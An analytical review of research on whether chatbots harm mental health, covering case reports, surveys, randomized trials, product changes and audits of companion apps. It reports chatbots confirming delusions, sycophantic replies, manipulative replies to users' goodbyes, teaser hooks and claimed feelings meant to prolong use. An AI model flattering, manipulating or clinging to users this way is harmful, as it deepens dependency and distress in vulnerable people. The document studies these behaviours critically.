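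Following a patient for longer can also change the diagnosis. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl whose parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, which had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her mania cleared up within three weeks. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. She also had a family history of mood disorder and a probable viral infection, and she regularly drank energy drinks. Someone reading only the chat transcript would have learned few of these details.

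Doctors publish the cases they find remarkable, so even a hundred such reports would not show how common these cases are. Chat logs collected systematically from a hospital's patients would be more useful. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes plans for such a study with Stanford University.

### Surveys of clinicians

Asking clinicians what they have seen can also uncover unrecorded cases. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises accounts from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, which The New York Times published in January 2026. The accounts were overwhelmingly negative, though some described patients who used chatbots to practise skills. A forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in the past year, and chatbots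 had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes.

A psychologist at Vanderbilt reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. The record search found only 28 in more than three years across the whole medical centre. The psychologist may see an unusual number of people with psychosis, or may ask patients about chatbots, in which case colleagues who don't ask are probably missing cases.

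Such accounts show that the problem occurs in many clinics, but they can't be added up. One clinician told the newspaper about a health worker on medication for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder who thought her dead brother was communicating with her through a chatbot. She is almost certainly the patient in Pierre and colleagues' case report, so combining the two sources would count her twice.

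The American Psychological Association surveyed a random sample of licensed US psychologists in April 2026. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36% reported patients becoming dependent on one and 15% reported patients having distorted thinking or delusions, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. In the same group, 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills.

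The 15% is the share of psychologists who had seen at least one case, not the share of patients affected. If each of these psychologists had ten patients who talked to chatbots, and cases occurred independently, a rate of 1.6% per patient would lead 15% of psychologists to see at least one. The survey also had a response rate of 6.3%, with 1,242 replies from more than 19,700 invitations. Such a low response rate removes much of the advantage of a random sample, because psychologists who had seen a worrying case may have been keener to reply.

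In a smaller survey, the Society of Digital Psychiatry asked members whether they had treated patients whose beliefs or symptoms AI had influenced. Of the 93 who answered, 31 said yes. But JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports this as a third having encountered, directly or through a close colleague, someone who used AI "for mental-health purposes". That is a much milder finding than the question implies, because it would include a patient who had asked ChatGPT for a breathing exercise.

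### Surveys of teenagers and young adults

Surveys of the public can reach people who have never seen a clinician. They measure common behaviour well, though the wording of the questions affects the answers.

| Survey | Ages | What it asked about | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Pew Research Center, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues, early 2025 | 12–21 | Advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
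| The Rithm Project | Teenagers | Personal and relational support | 18% |

Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support and 16% for casual conversation. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* gives the sample as 1,458 teenagers. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) reports Pew's 12% alongside the Rithm Project's 18% for "personal and relational support". That category could include help with wording a text to a friend, which a teenager might not call emotional support.

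*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a random sample of US households, and half of the people contacted replied. Among those aged 18 to 21, 22.2% had asked AI for mental health advice, but only 147 respondents were in that age group, so the true share could easily be 16% or 29%. Of all those who had asked for advice, 92.7% found it somewhat or very helpful. This figure is useful because studies of harmed users can't show how many people feel better after talking to a chatbot. But it is weak evidence of safety, because people may rate harmful advice as helpful, as the man who refused olanzapine probably would have.

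#### Delusion-like experiences

Buck and Maheux came closer to measuring harm in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. In July 2025 they surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific. Of the 846 who had used generative AI, 241 scored high on a screening questionnaire for early symptoms of psychosis.

| | High score | Low score |
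|---|---:|---:|
| Uses AI several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Regards AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Agrees that AI reveals they are special, unique or powerful | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| Agrees that AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% |

The two groups were about equally likely to have tried AI, so the difference lies in how they used it. Some of the link comes from overlap between the questions. A person who feels persecuted will score higher on the screening questionnaire and is also more likely to agree that AI has revealed persecutors. A high score, which more than a quarter of the sample had, does not mean that someone is becoming psychotic. One delusion item describes AI systems as an attempt by powerful people to control the world, a view that many people without delusions might regard as a political opinion.

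Like automated detectors, surveys can overcount rare harms. If even 1% of respondents tick the wrong box, carelessly or as a joke, their false reports can far outnumber the true cases.

### Why a link with depression has no direction

Kahlon and colleagues' figure of a 30% greater risk of depression comes from *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026). Perlis and colleagues surveyed an online panel in spring 2025 and measured depressive symptoms with the PHQ-9. Before adjustment, 32.0% of people who used AI every day had at least moderate symptoms, against 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and other differences, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate symptoms. Multiplying the odds by 1.29 raises a 25.9% risk to about 31%, so the increase in risk is closer to 20% than to 30%.

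The difference in average scores was also small, at about one point after adjustment. People who used AI several times a day scored slightly lower than those who used it once a day, although heavier use of a harmful product would usually do more damage. The analysis found no significant link at ages 18 to 24 and the largest odds ratio at ages 45 to 64, although the paper's summary describes the link as particularly strong among younger users.

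In the same data, 12.5% of people with at least moderate depressive symptoms used AI every day, compared with about 9.6% of the rest. The unadjusted odds ratio is about 1.35, the same as when comparing rates of depression between daily users and everyone else, because both comparisons use the same four groups of people. The odds ratio therefore can't show whether AI use contributes to depression or depression leads people to use AI.

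The survey also can't show whether depression or AI use came first, because the PHQ-9 covers symptoms over the past two weeks and the other question measures only how often people use AI. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit AI use causing depression, depression causing AI use, or neither. Someone who has lost a job, for example, may feel low and also have more time to talk to a chatbot. Adjusting for age and income removes only part of such differences.

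What people use AI for may be more informative than how often they use it. Perlis and colleagues found a significant link with personal use, but not with use for work or school. But personal use is a broad category, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2026) objected that asking for emotional advice is very different from improving one's writing style.

*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, covered eight uses of AI. How often students used AI overall was not linked to depressive symptoms. Students who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms, but the links with writing assistance and programming were a little stronger. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is unlikely to explain those two links. A student who is behind on an essay, for example, may be both miserable and eager for help.

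## Experiments and long-term studies that test for cause

If researchers toss a coin to decide which students use a chatbot, the groups will contain similar shares of students who are behind on an essay, lonely, sleeping poorly or going through their parents' divorce. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the assignment. Statistical adjustment can't rule out other causes in this way, because it accounts only for differences that somebody measured.

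Researchers can assign only what is reasonably safe. No ethics board would let them give people a chatbot that confirms delusions to see who became ill. They can vary a chatbot's tone, pay users to stop for a while, or compare a chatbot with another activity. They also remove dangers as they find them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day trial of personalised chatbots at Google DeepMind. In a pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so the team rewrote its instructions before the main trial. Such changes protect participants, but they also mean that trials tend to test safer chatbots than some people use at home.

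### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known experiment accompanied OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT's voice users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Seven of the researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI.

The team randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating with the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of topic. People talked about whatever they liked, a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for) or a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

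The table shows the effects of assignment separately from the association between outcomes and how long people chose to talk. The figures are regression coefficients, and a positive coefficient means a worse outcome.

| | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Assigned:* neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| *Assigned:* engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
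| *Assigned:* personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| *Chosen:* more time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

People who talked for longer also socialised less. Nobody was assigned to heavy use, so the last row does not prove that heavy use makes people lonely. Reports of the trial often present it as proof, and Fang and colleagues write in a heading that daily use "impacts" loneliness. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user chose to spend almost 28. The team adjusted for loneliness at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason.

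The effects of assignment are small. The 0.04 difference in loneliness is about a twentieth of the standard deviation, the typical spread between people. It may also be less certain than the paper's p-value of 0.005 implies. The standard formula gives a margin of error of about ±0.06 with about 327 people per group and initial loneliness predicting final loneliness as strongly as the team reports.

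Even the comparisons between assigned groups are not purely random, because the team adjusted them for time spent talking, which the assignment had changed. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those using text. If a voice harms people by keeping them talking, this adjustment hides that harm. The benefits of voice also faded among people who talked for longer, particularly with the neutral voice.

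Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all the groups, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that, without a comparison group that used no chatbot, these changes could reflect the season or the holidays.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

A larger trial varied how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Several of the researchers, including Kirk, worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The team used Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download, so they didn't need a developer's cooperation.

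A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The team found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user through humour, claimed feelings and interest in them. They shifted the model's numbers along that direction by a chosen amount, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). This lets researchers plot a dose-response curve, as pharmacologists do for a drug. The team also assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or UK politics.

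| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---:|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |

Most of these effects peaked at a moderate dose of about +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The team estimates that the typical model released in 2025 was at +0.28, so ordinary products were closer to the peak than to either extreme. The novelty also wore off, with people rating the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth.

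Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being. The estimate was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small average effects over a month. People who discussed their emotions ended slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Either the emotional conversations may have done harm, or the political ones may have done some good. To find out which, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people from another study who had talked to the AI only once. The emotional group did no worse than these people, which suggests that the political conversations helped, rather than that the emotional ones did harm. However, people had not been randomly assigned between the two studies.

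They also estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person shows a pattern of "dependency", growing sadder at parting while liking the chatbot less. If the conversations are also emotional, the estimate is one more for every 11. This pattern is much milder than addiction. Every participant was put into one of four patterns, so small changes may have counted. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

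The trial measured one belief relevant to delusions, that AI is really conscious. Many of the delusions reported to the Human Line Project involved this belief. After a month, people with a warm chatbot scored 4.9 points higher on it, whereas a single conversation had no clear effect. Most participants still rejected the belief, and a slightly higher average is very different from a fixed delusion.

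### Sycophancy and other people

Sycophancy is easier to test safely on everyday quarrels than on delusions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight turns.

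| Effect of the sycophantic reply, on a 7-point scale | Imagined disputes | Real conflict |
|---|---:|---:|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but one point on a 7-point scale is still large for one short conversation. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it without reducing its influence on their judgement. People in the live chat were also 13% more inclined to use the sycophantic chatbot again. The paper's title calls this intention "dependence", but it is much weaker than emotional dependence.

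Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. They also had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. The gap could therefore come partly from criticism making people more willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or make them worse at taking that person's perspective, compared with a neutral conversation.

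The main experiment assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent no less time with other people, but they became nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

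Sycophancy had no detectable effect on the other main outcomes: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and thinking oneself better than average. The social satisfaction result was exploratory, though the team had planned to examine it. It came from weekly surveys that the group without a chatbot did not take, so it can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot is worse than no chatbot.

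Users may still prefer the sycophantic style. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them.

### Asking users to stop

A "no chatbot" condition is hard to create because almost everyone in these trials might use a chatbot anyway. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 US ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, assigning each to either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the team checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

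Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, enough to move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. People in the 14-day group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general well-being did not improve. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group.

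This is the most direct evidence that ordinary chatbot use can make people lonelier. Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, instead of an AI. The effect is modest, though, and with a p-value of 0.03 it could still be due to chance. People knew which group they were in and may have expected a break to make them more sociable. Those in the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 in the other group, and more of them finished the study (86% compared with 74%). Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for dropouts.

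Heavy daily users did not benefit more from stopping than light users did. One would expect them to if the extra minutes of use had caused the loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial. People with older accounts did benefit more, perhaps because they had lost more of the habit of asking other people.

Observational studies can last much longer than experiments. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those using them intensively at the end had lower well-being and spent less time with others.

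Zhang and colleagues surveyed people twice, a year apart, but the results don't show whether use or well-being changed first. Use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later, once they accounted for initial well-being and current use. The remaining link was between use and well-being in the second survey, and either could have caused the other. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had also dropped out by then. A third survey would show whether changes in use come before changes in well-being.

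### Trials that looked for benefits

Talking to an AI companion can make people feel better straight away. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which this temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. Most longer trials have not found that the relief accumulates.

In one experiment, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a supportive chatbot or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a reduction of about 9%. The chatbot improved students' mood just after each conversation, PsyPost reports, but by the end they were no more or less lonely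 than those who kept a journal, so the trial found no harm.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people talked daily to an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This gives some reason to doubt that companions are unusually addictive, but people assigned a companion may be less likely to form a habit than people who seek one out.

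Chatbots that deliver therapy have better results for depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined trials of chatbots that teach people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Across ten studies with 1,301 people, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62), several times the loneliness effect in the deactivation trial. The results varied a good deal between studies, and eight studies of anxiety found almost no effect. These trials are not evidence that ChatGPT or Replika reduces depression, because their developers did not build them around a course of treatment.

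Some null results are too imprecise to rule out either benefit or harm. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* found no significant effect on loneliness in three trials with a total of 190 people. The confidence interval ranged from a reduction of 2.57 standard deviations to an increase of 1.23, which includes both a very large benefit and a serious harm.

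### Sudden changes to a product

When a company changes a chatbot on a known date, or for only some users, researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment, even if no ethics board would have let them impose it. They compare the trend among affected users with the trend among similar people whose product stayed the same. If distress fell by 10 points in the first group and by 3 in the second, the estimated effect would be a fall of 7 points. The estimate is valid only if distress would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the product change.

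| Change | Comparison it allows | What else changed or differed |
|---|---|---|
| Replika removed erotic role-play in early 2023 | Replika users and users of other companion apps | Italy's data protection authority had just acted against the app, and the press covered both events |
| ChatGPT's default moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025 | Paying users, who soon got GPT-4o back, and free users | GPT-5 differed in ability and safety as well as warmth, and people who pay may be more attached |
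| OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026 | People who still used it and other ChatGPT users | Users had notice and could move to another service |
| Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 | Users just under 18 and users just over 18 | The company also introduced age checks and promoted other features |

So far, researchers have mostly studied how users reacted when a chatbot was changed or removed. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that Replika changed its chatbot without warning, and that about half of its users had designated the chatbot as a romantic partner. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) cites research in which users experienced the change as the death of their companion. GPT-4o's removal provoked similar grief. In a Reddit community for people with AI partners, changes to models made up 16.73% of the discussion, according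 to *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025). *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found more than 80,000 posts about the end of AI relationships in five forums.

These posts are good evidence that withdrawing a chatbot suddenly can hurt people. They don't show that the attachment had been harmful, since people also grieve for good relationships. They also don't show how anyone was doing six months later. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that no published research had tested the claim that GPT-4o's successors were colder.

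Character.AI's ban offers the cleanest comparison of the four. People one month short of 18 differ little from people one month past it, except that the ban applies only to the younger group. Researchers could compare sleep, loneliness and emergency department visits between the two groups. They would also need data from before the ban, because turning 18 can mean leaving school or moving out of children's mental health services. Many teenagers probably lied about their age or switched to another app, which would make the effect of losing companion chat look smaller than it is. Because the comparison covers only people close to 18, it would provide little evidence about 13-year-olds.

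### Why a thousand people are too few

Trials of about a thousand people can detect small changes in an average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need:

people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)²

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, loneliness at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77 on a 1-to-4 scale. To detect a difference of 0.14 points, researchers would need 15.7 × 0.77² ÷ 0.14², or about 475 people in each of two groups. Adjusting for each person's initial loneliness could reduce this to about 110 per group, because most of the differences between people already existed at the start.

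For an event that either happens or doesn't, the formula uses its probability in each group:

people per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Population studies find that roughly 3 in 10,000 people develop psychosis for the first time in a year. Suppose that a chatbot doubles that risk.

| What the trial must detect | People per group |
|---|---:|
| Average loneliness differs by 0.14 points | 475 |
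| Risk of psychosis rises tenfold, over one year | 3,500 |
| Risk of psychosis doubles, over one year | 78,000 |
| Risk of psychosis doubles, over one month | 940,000 |

If a chatbot doubled the risk of psychosis, a trial that followed 500 people per group for a year would have an expected 0.15 cases in the comparison group and 0.30 in the chatbot group, with a 64% chance of no cases in either. Most of the trials above lasted a month or less, so the lack of reported psychosis in them is not reassuring.

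A trial can correctly report that it found no average effect even when a chatbot seriously harmed a few of its participants. For example, if a chatbot made one person in a thousand 2 points lonelier and didn't affect anyone else, average loneliness would rise by 0.002 points. Detecting that rise would take more than two million people per group.

### Designs that could reach rare harms

Trials can use fewer people if they study those at high risk. Suppose that 30% of patients recovering from a first psychotic episode relapse within a year. A trial would need about 290 people per group to detect a reduction to 20%. Researchers could assign half of the patients to a chatbot that challenges delusions and alerts a chosen relative, and let the rest continue as usual. Nobody would receive a more dangerous product than they already had. The trial would show whether chatbot design affects relapse,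 but not whether chatbots cause psychosis in people who had been well.

A trial that measures first episodes would need more participants than a university could recruit, but a large developer could easily reach that number. A developer that believes an update is safer could release it to a random half of users first and link consenting users to their health records. If the other half waited only two weeks for the update, the trial would need about two million people per group, which is possible for a product with a billion weekly users. The practical obstacles are getting consent and linking health records, since few countries have national registers that would make linking straightforward.

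Researchers can work without a developer's help by starting with people who have already become ill. They could compare these patients' chat logs with those of people who stayed well. They could also use a self-controlled case series, which compares each patient with themselves at different times, to check whether episodes begin more often in the weeks after exposure than in the same person's other weeks. Genes, childhood and personality can't explain a difference, because they are the same in both periods.

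A product update is a better exposure to study than heavy use, because early mania can cause heavy use but can't affect the date of an update. Researchers could check whether manic episodes among ChatGPT users became more common in the weeks after the sycophantic update of April 2025, and whether people who used only other chatbots showed the same rise. The worst version was live for only a few days, so they would need records from many hospitals to find enough cases.

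Trials of therapy chatbots could also provide evidence about harm. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, a six-week trial with 540 adults who had symptoms of anxiety or depression, included adverse events among its outcomes. If every chatbot trial recorded hospital admissions, new delusions and suicide attempts in the same way, researchers could pool the results. A hundred trials of that size would include 54,000 people, which is still too few to detect a doubling of first-episode psychosis within six weeks. But a pooled analysis might well detect a change in suicidal crises, which are much more common among people with depression.

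## Detecting designs that keep people talking

Critics often say that chatbot companies design their products to be addictive. This accusation combines three claims: a product has features that prolong use, the developer chose them for that reason, and they harm people. Suppose a chatbot answers a request for a recipe and then offers to write a shopping list. A researcher can see from the transcript whether the user kept talking, but would need the company's records to find out whether anyone chose to include such offers because they prolong use, and a study of users to find out whether the offers harmed them.

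### How companion apps answer a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied the moment when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found a farewell in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a companion app for well-being. The share rose above half in the longest conversations.

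They then tested six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times on each app, and two of them judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative. No real user sent any of these goodbyes, although the abstract calls them "1,200 real farewells".

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
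|---|---:|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% without Flourish, which the team had expected to do well. The manipulative replies took six forms:

| Form | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---:|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
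| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Hint of something to come | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
| Physical restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on talking | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies took more than one form.

These replies came after a very short chat, so they did not depend on a long relationship. But the definition is broad enough to include things a friend might well say, such as "You're leaving already?", which was the most common form. The results are also harder to interpret for Character.AI, where users create the characters and a jealous one may cling because its creator wrote it that way. The team did not test a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT for comparison.

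### Whether these replies keep people talking

To test whether the replies keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The last column of the table below shows their ratings.

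| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint of something to come | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies prolonged the conversation. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages sent after the hint, and it is so large because people who got a neutral reply sent almost none. The hint added about 82 seconds to the conversation.

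Much of this extra engagement consisted of people trying to leave. The team read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message, and in 75.4% of them the participant repeated that they were going. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Many others politely reassured the chatbot before they left. But everyone who wrote back after the hint was curious. Some may also have thought that Jessie's "one more thing" was part of the task they were being paid for.

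A further experiment with 1,160 people tested only the hint, which worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment unchanged at about 57, so greater enjoyment does not explain why people stayed.

The coercive replies (physical restraint) and the needy ones (emotional neglect) made readers more inclined to quit, warn others and say the company deserved to be sued. The hint had none of these effects, although readers still rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that tracked only time spent and cancellations would therefore have good reason to keep the hint and drop the rest. The experiments tested only a single goodbye, so they can't show whether users would tire of the hint if they heard it every night for a month.

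### Notifications, levels and paid intimacy

Companion apps also use features outside the conversation to bring people back. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. One researcher used each app as a new customer would, first without paying and then with a subscription, and the team annotated recordings of the screen. They counted 276 dark patterns, which they define as designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. Many of these obscured prices, but the team also found features that encourage frequent use or attachment:

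- Replika, Linky and Paradot reward users with in-app currency the first time they open the app each day.
- Linky and Paradot give users currency for turning on notifications. Linky then sent dozens a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens.
- Linky, Paradot and Replika give the relationship a level, and reaching higher levels unlocks features such as greater "intimacy" with the character.
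- Paradot announced that it was storing memories, then asked the user to upgrade before reading them.
- Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away.

The team also recorded 171 cases in which an app presented a character as human-like. In 61 of them, the character seemed to have emotions, desires or other inner states. Characters often expressed vulnerability or longing from the start. When the researcher said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!", while HiWaifu's sounded slightly hurt and walked away. The researcher sent only one such message to each app, so these examples don't measure how often characters respond this way.

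A recording is good proof that a feature exists. The totals are less suitable for ranking apps, because an app with more screens has more for annotators to count, and the researchers sometimes disagreed about when ordinary marketing becomes a dark pattern. They also used the apps only briefly, so they could not see how the apps behave after a year of use.

### Hooks in general-purpose chatbots

ChatGPT has shown a milder form of the same behavior. In a March 2026 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrases resemble the hint that kept people talking longest in the farewell experiment. In the entry, OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT used them but doesn't say how often or why.

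*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 models for engagement hooks, which it defines as tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for. It also tests for eight other behaviours, including flattery and claims of emotion. The test uses 969 opening messages, a third of them written by real users and the rest adapted from real messages, and another model judges the replies.

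| Model | Checks failed |
|---|---:|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
| Grok 3 | 67.3% |

The team selected messages that older models had answered badly, so ordinary users would see fewer failures than the test found. The overall score also combines nine behaviours, so a model could improve its score while using more hooks.

Grok's first place contrasts sharply with an assessment by Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that reviews media for families, which found in January that Grok's companion characters offered explicit erotic role-play with game-like mechanics. Grok 4.7 came out months later, which may explain part of the difference. But Huang and colleagues tested the model, whereas the companion feature adds characters and rewards to it, so a good score for a model doesn't show that an app built on it is safe.

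### Evidence from inside the companies

An audit cannot show why a feature exists. De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, but acknowledge that they don't know how the behaviour arises or whether the designers are aware of it.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) explores whether an outside auditor could detect a business's hidden manipulative aim from a chatbot's replies alone. Such an audit could help expose a company that secretly instructed its chatbot to manipulate customers. It would be less useful if the manipulation emerged in training rather than from an instruction.

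The best public evidence on OpenAI comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, said this was controversial among staff at the time. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

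OpenAI engineers made many candidate versions of an update to GPT-4o and kept the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. In an A/B test of these, users came back more often when they had HH, a sycophantic version. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH did too much to prolong conversations, but OpenAI released it.

This is good evidence that OpenAI considered return visits when it chose between versions, but weaker evidence that it wanted people to become dependent. Users also liked HH's replies, and the reporting does not show how much weight each measure carried. OpenAI decided to withdraw HH within days.

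OpenAI was still under pressure to grow in October 2025, when Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI could reach that goal by attracting new people or by getting existing users to open the app on more days, and only the second would suggest growing dependence.

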